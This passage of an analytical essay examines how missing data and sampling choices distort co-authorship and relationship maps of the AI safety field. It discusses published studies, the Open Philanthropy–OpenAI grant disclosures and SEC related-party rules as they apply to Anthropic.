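Kossinets suggests a similar check for a mapped organisation. Researchers follow its members' ties outwards and see whether the number of components, the average path length and the clustering change much. If they don't, the boundary probably did little to distort the map. The full check goes as many steps outwards as the longest of the shortest paths between members, which for AI safety could take in a large part of computer science. Even one step would show which members have most of their ties outside the map.

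### What happens when people or papers go missing

The twelve-person network was made up to illustrate a point, so it doesn't show how much a missing group distorts results in real data. Kossinets studied this using the condensed matter physics section of an online archive of research papers, with data from 1995 to 1999 on 16,726 authors and 22,016 papers. On average, each author had written 3.5 papers and had 5.69 co-authors. The largest connected component contained 13,861 authors, or 83%.

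Kossinets treated this network as complete, deleted parts of it at random, and measured what was left, averaging over 50 runs. There were three main kinds of deletion. The first removed authors, as when a boundary rule leaves people out. The second removed papers and kept the authors, as when a map leaves out whole contexts in which people interact. The third imitated a survey that some people don't answer. A tie survived if either person reported it, so the only ties lost were between people who had both failed to reply.

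The table shows which way each measure moved. The percentages are roughly how much could be missing before the error passed 10%.

| Measure | Authors missing | Papers missing | Survey non-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean degree | Falls (10%) | Falls (14%) | Falls (30%) |
| Clustering | Hardly changes | Rises (25%) | Falls (35%) |
| Tendency of well-connected people to work with each other | Rises slightly | Rises (30%) | Falls (35%) |
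| Size of largest component | Falls (8%) | Falls (15%) | Falls (at least 30%) |
| Average path length in largest component | Rises (at least 20%) | Rises (at least 20%) | Rises (50%) |

In the physicists' coauthorship network, the size of the largest component was the measure most sensitive to missing data. It was off by a tenth when only 8% of authors were missing, so a map that leaves out a few people can make a field look more fragmented than it is. Missing papers distorted mean degree less than missing authors did, because many physicists had written several papers with the same people, and a tie stays in the network as long as one of those papers is included.

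Non-response was the mildest problem. If 30% of people ignore a survey that asks them to name one another, both people in a pair will fail to reply only about 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and at least one person will still report each of the other ties. If the survey instead asks which groups people belong to, anyone who does not reply is missing from the map, along with all their ties, just as if the boundary rule had left them out.

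The clustering results are the most relevant to arguments about cliques. When papers are missing from the data, each remaining paper's authors stay fully connected to one another, but these groups lose many of the shared authors who linked them to other groups. The network then looks more cliquish than it is. A map of AI safety that covers conference papers but omits workshops, blog posts and joint projects may well have this fault. Non-response lowers measured clustering, so the two errors can partly cancel out, and Kossinets notes that correcting only one of them may make the estimate worse.

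Surveys that limit how many names people can give also lose ties, mostly among the best-connected people. To keep the error in mean degree within 10%, each physicist would have needed room for about nine names if one person's report was enough to record a tie, and about 31 if both people had to name each other. Many people would struggle to fill in a form that long, and a survey that asks for "your five closest collaborators" falls well short of either figure.

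Kossinets did not report density. Unlike mean degree, density stays roughly the same when people are removed at random, because the average number of ties and the size of the group shrink in about the same proportion. Choosing eight of the twelve invented people at random would give an average density of 0.23, the same as for the full network. But boundary rules tend to keep people who already belong together, and in the invented network every rule that drops one or two whole groups raises the density. A high density on a map of selected people is therefore partly a result of the selection.

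Kossinets acknowledges that these simulations have limits. They use one archive from the 1990s and random networks of the same size, and the safe percentages often differed between the two. A boundary rule for AI safety would also remove people by criteria such as employer or publications, not randomly. The directions in the table are probably a better guide to other fields than the percentages.

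### How far to trust a ranking

Later simulations measured centrality, which Kossinets did not. In *Structural effects of network sampling coverage I*, Smith and Moody (2013) removed people at random from 12 real networks and measured centralization, the degree to which a few people hold most of the centrality. Centralization was quite sensitive to missing people when it was based on betweenness or on Bonacich centrality, which is closely related to eigenvector centrality. It was robust when based on how many people name someone or on how near someone is to everyone else. Larger and more centralized networks were generally more robust.

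Smith, Moody and Morgan (2017) found in a follow-up, *Network sampling coverage II*, that the bias gets worse when central people are more likely to be missing. Bonacich centrality was again among the most affected measures. This is a problem for maps of AI safety because company researchers who cannot publish and funders who write no papers may be among the best-connected people in the field.

Boundary rules often exclude whole groups, and *Non-Randomly Sampled Networks* (Hsieh, Ko and colleagues, 2018) shows that the resulting bias depends on which groups are more likely to be missing. For *The impact of partially missing communities on the reliability of centrality measures* (2017), Martin generated networks of 1,000 nodes divided into communities, removed between 2.5% and 50% of the nodes, and compared the remaining nodes' centrality rankings before and after. The rankings generally survived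 better when the missing nodes came from the same communities than when they were scattered. If a map leaves out an entire group, most of the ties among everyone else are still there. The exception was betweenness in networks with a few highly connected hubs, where the rankings were slightly less reliable when the missing nodes came from the same communities. Many real networks have such hubs.

The invented network shows why this is only partly reassuring. Martin scored reliability with a rank correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. Dropping E1 to E4 and ranking the other eight people by betweenness gives a fairly high correlation of 0.80 with their order on the full map. L2 stays first, and A2 and A4 stay last. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from L1, the only one of the eight with a tie to a funder or nonprofit, who falls from second place to joint fourth.

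## Two published co-authorship maps and the samples behind them

Two recent studies mapped who writes papers with whom in AI safety research. One describes a connected field, and the other a deep split between AI safety and AI ethics. Much of the difference comes from which papers each study included and what it measured.

### Two hundred papers chosen by hand

For *What holds AI safety together*, two social science doctoral students at Columbia University set out to map what people in the field regard as its canon. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They started with landmark papers and found others by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum (LessWrong's more selective offshoot), and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked their choices against four reading lists: LessWrong's "Best Of" posts on AI safety,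 the recommended reading of a Berkeley research centre, a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook.

Each pair of authors on an n-author paper gets a tie of weight 1/√(n−1). The post calls this Newman's weighting, but the physicist Mark Newman's formula is 1/(n−1), the weighting described earlier. With the square root, each author of a 101-author paper has 100 ties of weight 0.1, which add up to ten, instead of one under Newman's formula. Papers with many authors therefore still count for more than papers with few.

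Over 95% of the authors belong to a single component, meaning that some chain of co-authors links nearly all of them. The students take this to suggest "a generally densely connected community", but it doesn't show how dense the ties are. Academics and company researchers form separate clusters. The authors who connect them often gave different affiliations on different papers, mostly because they had changed employers mid-career. Authors with multiple affiliations make up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness.

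These two percentages can both be right if far fewer than a quarter of the 1,815 authors score above the 75th percentile. A full quarter would be about 454 authors, and 60% of that is 272, but at most 181 authors have multiple affiliations. Far fewer than a quarter score above the 75th percentile when most authors have the same score. That is likely here, because the co-authors of anyone with only one paper in the collection all have ties to one another, which gives that person a betweenness of zero.

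This also weakens the finding. Only authors with more than one paper can score above zero or have different affiliations on different papers, so higher scores and changes of affiliation would tend to go together even if changing jobs did nothing to connect the field. A fairer test would compare authors with the same number of papers and see whether those who had moved scored higher.

The students also mapped institutions, giving more weight to collaborations that involve more people on both sides. If institutions A and B contribute a and b authors to a paper, the tie has a weight of ln(1 + ab). Five authors from each give a weight of 3.26, while nine from one and one from the other give 2.30. In this map too, 95.6% of the institutions are in one component. Elite universities have the highest eigenvector centrality. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers in the sample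 but rank much lower in centrality, so the students call them "surprisingly insular".

A paper written entirely by Anthropic staff adds to Anthropic's output but creates no tie to another institution, so the ranking is reasonable evidence that the companies do much of their work internally. The ranking doesn't show that AI safety is unusual in this respect. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (Maganur and Kejriwal, 2026) examined about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted before peer review) from 2021 to 2025. In every major subfield examined, the share of papers with both academic and company authors was well below what would be expected if authors teamed up at random. People mostly write with colleagues, so almost any field would fall short of random mixing, but the result suggests that the gap between companies and universities extends across AI research.

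### What readers of the map objected to

One reader thought 200 papers was too few and asked whether the students had included the work of MATS and similar fellowship programmes. MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers. The reader estimated that the publication lists of the organisations they named would yield 400 to 500 papers, many of them missing from the map.

The same reader suggested that fellowships might explain why universities looked so central, since these programmes borrow mentors from other institutions. Suppose a graduate student spends a summer at MATS with a mentor from Anthropic and lists their university on the resulting paper. The map then shows a tie between the university and Anthropic but omits MATS. If the student lists MATS on their next paper, they count as multiply affiliated without having changed careers. The objection therefore affects both main findings,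 the importance of universities and of people with several affiliations. The students accepted that the centrality of universities might be an artefact and said they would check how many of their multiply affiliated authors were fellows or mentors.

Another reader advised them to build a much larger and less selective collection of papers and see whether the results changed. They agreed this was an important check and planned to do it eventually. They had considered choosing papers by fixed criteria from the start, but worried that keywords would distort the picture of such a fragmented, interdisciplinary field.

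A third reader said the students should state openly that the map shows what a few forums, teachers and textbook writers treat as canon. This reader suggested looking at citations too, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200 papers, has about 5,000 citations. Anna Thieser, one of the students, replied that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and asked which people or institutions would balance theirs. She said they had considered citations but found them harder to interpret, partly because researchers cite work they disagree with. She also said they wanted to add a comparison case, such as research on making AI more capable, or an emerging technology with similar ties to industry. Without one, it is hard to say whether the pattern is specific to AI safety.

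The students promised a follow-up with revised graphs. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, an abstract for a sociology conference in August 2026, appears to come from the same project. It again describes AI safety as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and says that researchers with "hybrid credentials" connect academia and companies. The abstract gives no figures, so it doesn't show whether the objections changed the results.

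### Safety and ethics at twelve conferences

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller asked how separate AI safety researchers are from those who study AI ethics topics such as bias, privacy and accountability. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, ethics and security.

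Roytburg and Miller kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but their false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions agreed with 109 and 113 of them.

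The keywords still determined which camp a paper belonged to. Each paper's score was its number of safety-keyword matches divided by all its keyword matches, so 1 meant pure safety and 0 meant pure ethics. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. The safety keywords include "testing" and "validation", and the ethics keywords include "transparency" and "copyright", so a fairness paper that mentions validation could count as mixed.

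Each author's score combined the scores of their papers. Of the 4,564 authors with more than one paper, 2,328 (51%) were mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of ties were between authors in the same camp. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% were to another safety author, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. If two groups of similar size mixed at random, about half of their ties would be within groups, so there is clearly some separation.

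To get 83.1%, Roytburg and Miller must have put mixed authors, who make up half the network, in one camp or the other. They describe the figure as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But under their definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, because that paper would have to be both pure safety and pure ethics. If the calculation included only pure authors, 100% of ties would be within a camp. The three percentages also fit together exactly if every author is in one camp or the other. For every 100 ties between the camps, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%.

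Co-authors' labels also depend partly on the same papers. If two people have written two papers each, one of them together, the joint paper is half the evidence for each person's label. They will often end up in the same camp for that reason alone. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels and by rewiring the ties at random, but neither test corrects for this overlap. Labelling each member of a pair only from papers written without the other would correct for it.

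Roytburg and Miller also built a network in which papers are the nodes and shared authors create the ties. In this network, no paper's label depends on another's, and the split is weaker. Of all ties, 71.2% connect papers in the same camp, and only 46.5% of the ties involving a safety paper connect it to another safety paper. They attribute the difference to a small number of authors who work in both fields, though their method of labelling authors may also explain some of it.

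The distances between authors are also less clear-cut than the word "schism" suggests. An appendix to the preprint of the study shows what share of pairs are within a given number of steps of each other:

| Steps | Safety–safety | Ethics–ethics | Safety–ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

In the table, a pair from opposite camps is more likely to be connected within five steps than two ethics researchers are, which suggests that ethics researchers are themselves spread out in the network. The study correctly emphasises that the 16.9% rate for cross-camp pairs is below the 21.5% expected with shuffled labels, but by seven steps the gap between the camps is no longer statistically significant.

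### Do a few people hold the two camps together?

Roytburg and Miller report that the top 5% of authors by number of ties, about 228 people, lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The top 1%, about 46 people, lie on 58.0%. The abstract refers to 5% of papers, but the results table ranks authors. They conclude that exchange between the fields is "critically dependent on a few central individuals".

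To test this, they removed the best-connected authors and measured the paths again. They did the same with shuffled labels, and with ties rewired at random so that each author kept the same number. The percentages below are the share of paths that run through the top 5%:

| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
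| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Most of the concentration has little to do with safety and ethics. When the labels are shuffled, 86.4% of the paths between the two arbitrary groups still run through the same 5% of people, because they are the busiest in the whole network. Even with random ties, the figure is 77.0%.

The study also says that connectivity falls far faster in the real network than in the comparisons, but the table shows it falling faster in the comparison with rewired ties. The share carried by the top 1% drops to zero after 100 removals in the real network and in both comparisons. A figure of exactly zero suggests that the list of top authors was not updated after removals, and that everyone on it had been removed by then.

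A better test of fragility would count how many pairs can still reach each other after someone is removed. In the invented twelve-person network, everyone can reach everyone else, but removing L2 leaves only 23 of the remaining 55 pairs (42%) connected, so that network does depend on one person. Roytburg and Miller may be right that theirs depends on a few, but the share of paths running through a fixed list of people doesn't establish it.

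They did show that removing central authors leaves the camps more separate. Removing 400 raised the share of ties within the same camp from 83.1% to 90.7%. Removing L2 from the invented network has a similar effect, raising the share of ties within the three groups from 80% to 91%.

### Connected and divided at once

The two studies' findings are compatible. In the invented network, 12 of the 15 ties connect people in the same group, of which there are three, yet all twelve people belong to a single component. A critic could correctly call this network 80% insular, while a defender could correctly call it 100% connected.

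The 200-paper map has a similar structure, with separate academic and company clusters linked by a few people. The students interpret this structure as a trading zone, while Roytburg and Miller interpret theirs as a schism, partly because the two groups began with different expectations. Roytburg and Miller think safety and ethics researchers should work together more, so they treat missing ties as a problem. The students think some distance between universities and companies is useful because it lets the two exchange knowledge and money while staying independent.

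The students did not classify their papers as safety or ethics, so their map can't show whether those camps are separate. A collection of widely admired papers is also likely to be well connected. Searching for prominent researchers brings in several papers by the same person, and each joins another group of co-authors to the main component. The 200 papers have 1,815 different authors, an average of at least nine per paper, and long author lists create many ties.

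Roytburg and Miller's choice of conferences probably has the opposite effect. Two of their twelve are specialist ethics conferences, which supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. The security conference they include as a venue for safety work supplies only 112. Most of the safety papers therefore come from large general conferences, so the two groups differ partly in where they publish.

The study also leaves out the 2025 papers from two of the largest machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, because they were not yet in the official records. This omission may be large. *Whose Safety?*, which uses a narrower definition of safety but includes both conferences' 2025 papers, found 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over those years, so well over half date from 2025. Collaborations that began during this growth could have widened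 or narrowed the split.

Other evidence does support a separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints from safety laboratories and used a language model to judge how each paper dealt with the other field, classing 95.4% of papers as disengaged from it. Three quarters of ethics papers never mentioned safety research, and 60% of safety papers never mentioned ethics research. These results make it less likely that the split appears only because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints. But "disengaged" covers any paper that doesn't discuss the other field in some depth, including technical papers with no reason to.

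### Who never appears on a paper

Both maps leave out research that never becomes a paper. Transformer describes a 2023 post in which David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave for avoiding academic venues. Some said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers or were too busy. Others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. People who give that last reason probably have few outside collaborators, so leaving them out makes the field look more open than it is. Adding forum posts would also bring in many people who write alone, so the largest component would contain a smaller share of the field.

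The students used forums to find papers and had no rule against preprints, so their map should miss less of this work. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints because they had not been peer reviewed and to avoid counting the same work twice. They also noted that finding preprints by following links between authors would favour people who were already close to one another. Excluding preprints was a sensible precaution against this bias, and the 200-paper collection is more exposed to it because it grew partly through searches for prominent people.

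Company reports are another gap. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a survey of the field's research, says that the system cards OpenAI publishes with new models contain a large amount of its public safety work. Treating everyone credited on a system card as a co-author would add a huge cluster of ties within the company and make it look even more insular, but it would also add ties to other organisations if the card credits outside testers. OpenAI's internal review can also affect what gets published. A former employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff comb through papers, and that people avoid projects they expect to have trouble publishing.

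Both maps mostly leave out policy staff, funders and event organisers. This could hide connections between researchers who have never written together but depend on the same funder or adviser. It could also hide divisions, because people in policy may have separate circles. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that Ahmed and colleagues studied forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions in their ethnographic work on the safety community. People can influence one another through all of these without writing a paper together.

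### Why human-AI teaming looks so fragmented

The co-authorship map of another new field looks quite different. In *Networks of the Future*, Zhou and Karaman (2025) mapped human-AI teaming, which studies how people and AI systems work together. They searched the publication database Scopus for variations of the term and found 966 usable publications from 2003 to 2025, by 2,860 authors. These authors averaged 5.9 co-authors each, but the network had 475 components, and the largest contained only 540 people, or 19%. Zhou and Karaman call this "severe fragmentation" and warn that psychology could splinter into small, isolated specialties.

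The sampling methods differ too much to conclude that AI safety, with over 95% of authors in one component, is five times as united as human-AI teaming. In a keyword search, two teams that have written together about aviation or robotics will look unconnected if none of their joint papers mentions human-AI teaming. Missing papers shrink the largest component, as in Kossinets's experiments with the physicists. The canon's compilers, by contrast, looked for more work by people they had already found.

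The largest component's share of authors also depends on the period a map covers. In Zhou and Karaman's data, it is 19% across all years, but 6.6% for 2022 papers alone and 4.4% for 2025 papers alone. Authors have less chance to write with several teams in a single year. The fall from 2022 to 2025 might reflect real fragmentation, as Zhou and Karaman believe, or the arrival of many new teams that have not yet worked with others.

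They also compare human-AI teaming with older fields. The largest component contained 92.6% of authors in biomedicine, 88.7% in high-energy physics, 59.3% in tourism research and 57.2% in computer science. But biomedical authors averaged 6.4 papers each in the data and physicists 11.6, compared with 1.4 for human-AI teaming. People with more papers have more chances to connect separate groups, so the percentages partly reflect how much of each person's work the data include.

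To compare AI safety with human-AI teaming fairly, a researcher would have to sample both in the same way. One option is to search Scopus for a few safety terms over the same years. Another is to ask experts in human-AI teaming for 200 classic papers and see how many of the authors are connected. I expect the first would make AI safety look more fragmented and the second would make human-AI teaming look more united, but nobody can tell by how much without trying it.

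### What a shared byline can show

Co-authorship is useful evidence because the co-authors have publicly acknowledged working on the same thing, the paper has a date, and anyone can check it. Thieser and her colleague preferred it to citations because it is easier to interpret and because they were studying collaboration, not influence.

Co-authorship shows little about how closely people worked together, and two colleagues who talk every day may never publish together. A tie from 2016 stays on a map of the whole period even if the two people haven't been in touch since. Separate co-authorship groups may still read and use each other's work, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge when they describe their results as a measure of "social and institutional separation".

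In the acknowledgements of their own paper, they thank three people for reviewing early versions. This is public evidence of advice, but a map built only from author lists would show no tie between those three people and the authors.

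## Marriages, shared homes and informal advice in the public record

Marriages and shared homes, like the advice that authors acknowledge in their papers, usually become public only because an institution or the people involved chose to mention them. The best-documented case in AI safety involves Open Philanthropy, OpenAI and two future founders of Anthropic.

### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for giving OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Under the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

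A two-sentence section near the end of the page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

A map built only from grants and board seats would show two ties, the grant and Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board. It would connect Karnofsky to Open Philanthropy, the organisation he ran, only through OpenAI. Staff lists would correct this and add three ties, and the disclosure adds another seven.

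| Ties | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy–OpenAI | Grant | Grant records |
| Karnofsky–OpenAI | Board seat | Board list |
| Karnofsky–Open Philanthropy | Job | Staff list |
| Dario Amodei–OpenAI, Christiano–OpenAI | Job | Staff list |
| Dario Amodei–Open Philanthropy, Christiano–Open Philanthropy | Advice | Disclosure |
| Karnofsky–Dario Amodei, Karnofsky–Christiano, Dario Amodei–Christiano | Shared home | Disclosure |
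| Karnofsky–Daniela Amodei | Engagement | Disclosure |
| Dario Amodei–Daniela Amodei | Siblings | Disclosure |

There are 15 possible ties among these four people and two organisations. The disclosure raises the number on the map from five to twelve, and Daniela Amodei appears only because of it. The disclosure would not change a map that showed only organisations, because the grant already links the two.

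The disclosure names only the people who mattered to this grant, not everyone who lived in the house. Eight years later, Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei had lived with Dario while engaged to each other. A mapmaker who treats such a disclosure as a complete list of the household will miss some ties.

Open Philanthropy presented the relationships partly as an advantage. It expected "some informal relationships" between the two staffs, and their shared location in San Francisco, to help the organisations communicate. Communication mattered because Open Philanthropy wanted influence more than it wanted to fund any particular project. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for more alignment research. Open Philanthropy hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with other groups worried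 about AI risk, such as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which it also funded. A board member who already knows the researchers well is probably better placed to do this.

The same relationships made it harder for outsiders to trust that Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI impartially. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations best suited to such a partnership, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say which advisers gave which opinions, and it also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations. Still, the two advisory ties are probably more relevant to judging the decision than the shared house, because advisers contributed directly to the assessment.

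The disclosure can't show whether any of these ties changed the outcome. Open Philanthropy gave reasons for the grant that would also have applied without personal ties: OpenAI was working openly towards transformative AI, employed leading researchers and did advanced work. OpenAI had also approached Open Philanthropy first to ask about funding for safety research. One well-documented grant isn't enough to establish whether personal ties affect grants in general. A researcher would need to compare many similar applicants with and without such ties.

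### Karnofsky's later roles

Karnofsky served on OpenAI's board until 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic with Dario Amodei and several colleagues.

Karnofsky discussed the resulting conflict when he left Open Philanthropy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He wrote that he no longer did much grantmaking, but that people could easily assume he did because he used to oversee it. He thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his role in its funding decisions, especially since he was "married to the President of a major AI company". He stayed on its board, at least for the time being.

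This disclosure is unusually good evidence for a network map because Karnofsky made the tie public himself, connected it to a professional role and explained why it mattered. It does not show whether the marriage had affected any particular grant, and he did not suggest that it had.

Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, responded to Karnofsky's announcement by thanking Daniela Amodei for "luring him to San Francisco" for their first meeting. This even earlier informal tie preceded all the grants that Karnofsky went on to oversee, but no grant or board record would show it.

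Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. Some critics count this as part of the same conflict of interest. Others reply that the money did not go through Open Philanthropy, so calling it the funder's conflict overstates the link. A map could reflect either view. If it treats Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy as one node, the investment ties the funder directly to Anthropic, whereas separate nodes connect the funder to Anthropic through Moskovitz.

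Anthropic hired Karnofsky in January 2025. Mathews and Goldman found that the company had not announced the hire, though Karnofsky had updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed that he was a "member of the technical staff" who reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, and was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

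A map of jobs would show Karnofsky as an ordinary member of the technical staff, without the family ties that put him next to the company's president and two steps from its chief executive. Critics can reasonably ask whether someone so close to a company's leaders should help write the rules meant to restrain it. But he had relevant experience. By the time he joined Carnegie, he had spent more than a year helping to design safety commitments of this kind, under which companies look for early signs of danger and pause if they lack adequate protections.

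These ties also need dates. A map that pools everything from 2017 to 2025 would show Karnofsky tied to OpenAI and Anthropic at once, although he left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic's staff in 2025. The mapmaker would also have to choose one label for a couple who were engaged and later married.

### Why disclosures like this became rare

According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy has generally not published relationships between its staff and grantees since August 2017, five months after it announced the OpenAI grant. It also removed most of its old disclosures, but kept a few that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand why it had made a grant.

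The disclosures still online are therefore a poor sample of personal ties. Open Philanthropy kept some because they were already well known, and those are likely to involve prominent people and large grants. Anyone who used the disclosures to estimate how common personal ties are, or where they occur, would probably find the ties concentrated among the field's leaders, though the actual pattern could be quite different.

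Open Philanthropy said it made the change because its view of what was important to publish had evolved and because some disclosures "seemed to unnecessarily infringe on the privacy" of staff and grantees. It also defends making grants where a personal connection exists. The staff who assess possible grants often have strong connections in their fields, and it believes that ruling out everyone they know would mean missing some of its best opportunities.

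The funder still collects this information internally. According to a later summary of its conflict of interest policy, it asks each grant investigator to list family members, romantic partners, close friends, mentors and people they have mentored, wherever these overlap with the grants they handle. The list also includes former employers and anyone who supports the investigator financially. Investigators must update it at least once a year.

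Open Philanthropy's legal team then decides which conflicts need action. The investigator may only have to tell the others who approve the grant. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer assesses the proposal or the investigator withdraws. The choice depends partly on how close the relationship is and whether another suitable reviewer is available.

These lists would be very useful to someone mapping the network, though they cover only ties between grant investigators and possible grantees, not ties among grantees. The public summary contains no names or totals, but it acknowledges that many staff are active in the organisations and communities that benefit from the funder's money, or have close personal ties to them. Critics and defenders can therefore agree that such ties are common at Open Philanthropy, but outsiders don't know how common they are or which grants they involve.

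The critics' main objection is that outsiders now have to trust the process. If Open Philanthropy considered a grant like the OpenAI one today, with the same engagement and shared house, it might never disclose either publicly. Some critics go further and argue that a funder should not support any organisation that employs the partner of one of the funder's staff, even if that staff member takes no part in the decision. They reason that other funders could support the work if it were good enough.

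Such a ban would be stricter than what some other institutions require. One person who checked the policies of the Carnegie and Gates foundations and the guidance of the National Council of Nonprofits found that all three called for disclosure and sometimes for withdrawal from the decision, but none banned the funding. Defenders also point out that public disclosure exposes people who never agreed to it, such as a grantee's partner or housemate, who may not work in AI safety.

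Both concerns are reasonable, and publishing totals would partly address them. Open Philanthropy could report each year how many grants involved a disclosed relationship, how much money those grants added up to and how often an investigator withdrew, without naming anyone. Critics could then see how common conflicts were. A mapmaker still couldn't draw the ties, but would have some idea of how many were missing.

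Other organisations in effective altruism have varied in how much they disclose about conflicts of interest. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, drafted a policy that would make some conflicts public. For the post *Make CoI Policies Public*, the blogger jefftk looked for organisations' conflict of interest policies and found that Giving What We Can had published a list of its main potential conflicts but not the policy itself. Rethink Priorities and the EA Foundation offered theirs only on request. jefftk found no policy for Charity Entrepreneurship or Founders Pledge.

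The same post ends by disclosing that jefftk's wife was then on the board of the charity evaluator GiveWell, worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism and had previously been president of Giving What We Can. It also discloses that jefftk's employer had received money from Open Philanthropy. This one marriage connects people with past or present ties to several organisations. But people who volunteer such disclosures may well be more open than average, so a map that relies on them will show more ties around candid people than around others.

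### What US securities law makes public

Companies that offer shares to the public in the United States must disclose certain personal ties under two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator.

Under Item 401(d), a company must state any family relationship among its directors, its executive officers and people chosen for those posts, whether or not money changes hands. The Code of Federal Regulations (1997) defines this as one by blood, marriage or adoption "not more remote than first cousin". SEC staff confirmed in 2008 that the rule applies even when a director's wife is the first cousin of an executive officer.

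Item 404(a), by contrast, applies only when money is involved. *Transactions with related persons, promoters and certain control persons*, in the June 2026 version of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a company to describe any transaction of more than $120,000 in which the company takes part and a "related person" has a material interest. The threshold can be lower for small companies. Related persons include directors, executive officers, large shareholders and their immediate families. The company must name the person, explain the relationship and give the approximate amount.

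The definition of immediate family covers spouses, children, parents, siblings, step-parents, stepchildren and close in-laws, as well as anyone else who shares the household, related or not, except tenants and employees. It excludes first cousins who live elsewhere.

The SEC's *Item 404 of Regulation S-K* (2007), a set of staff interpretations, treats some jobs as transactions. For example, if a director's child works for the company and earns more than $120,000 a year, the company should disclose all of the child's compensation, not just salary. Only current relationships count, so a director's former son-in-law is no longer a related person. The interpretations cover the sister of a director's wife but not that sister's husband.

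The regulator has enforced the rule against the payments company Shift4, which settled charges that it failed to disclose what it had paid to close relatives of its directors and executives.

The table shows how both rules apply to some relationships a mapmaker might care about, assuming that the company is subject to the rules and that the $120,000 threshold applies.

| Relationship | Item 401(d): family | Item 404(a): transactions |
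|---|---|---|
| Two executive officers who are siblings | Yes | Only if a qualifying transaction exists |
| Two executive officers who are first cousins | Yes | Not because they are cousins |
| A director's spouse on the ordinary staff | No | Yes, if paid over $120,000 |
| A director's unrelated housemate on the ordinary staff | No | Probably, if paid over $120,000 and not the director's tenant or employee |
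| Two junior researchers who share a house | No | No |
| A director and a close friend who gives free advice | No | No |

Housemates are the hardest case because this rule in the Code of Federal Regulations does not specify whether people who rent a house together share a household, or whether the exception for tenants covers them. The exception may be meant only for a director's lodgers.

This uncertainty would have mattered in 2017 if OpenAI had been a listed company. Once Karnofsky joined its board, Dario Amodei and Christiano might have become related persons by living with him, and OpenAI might have had to disclose their pay. The engagement alone would not have counted, because a fiancée is not a spouse. The two researchers' advice to Open Philanthropy would not have counted either, because OpenAI was not a party to it. Disclosure under the securities rules could therefore have revealed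 the shared home but not the advisory ties, which were more relevant to the grant.

On 13 November 2026, the SEC proposed overhauling how companies report executive pay. Its *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists Item 404 among the rules the proposal would amend. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the proposal is not final and that companies must keep following the existing requirements. A mapmaker comparing filings from different years should check which version of the rules applied to each.

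### The rules applied to Anthropic

Anthropic became subject to these requirements when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, identifies Dario Amodei as chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Item 401(d) therefore requires the company to state that they are siblings.

Karnofsky falls under Item 404(a) because he is married to a director. If Anthropic paid him more than $120,000, it has to disclose his pay and the relationship. The lower threshold for small companies doesn't apply, because Anthropic did not register as one. Unlike an ordinary annual filing, a first registration must also cover the two financial years before the most recent complete one, so the period includes his hiring in January 2025.

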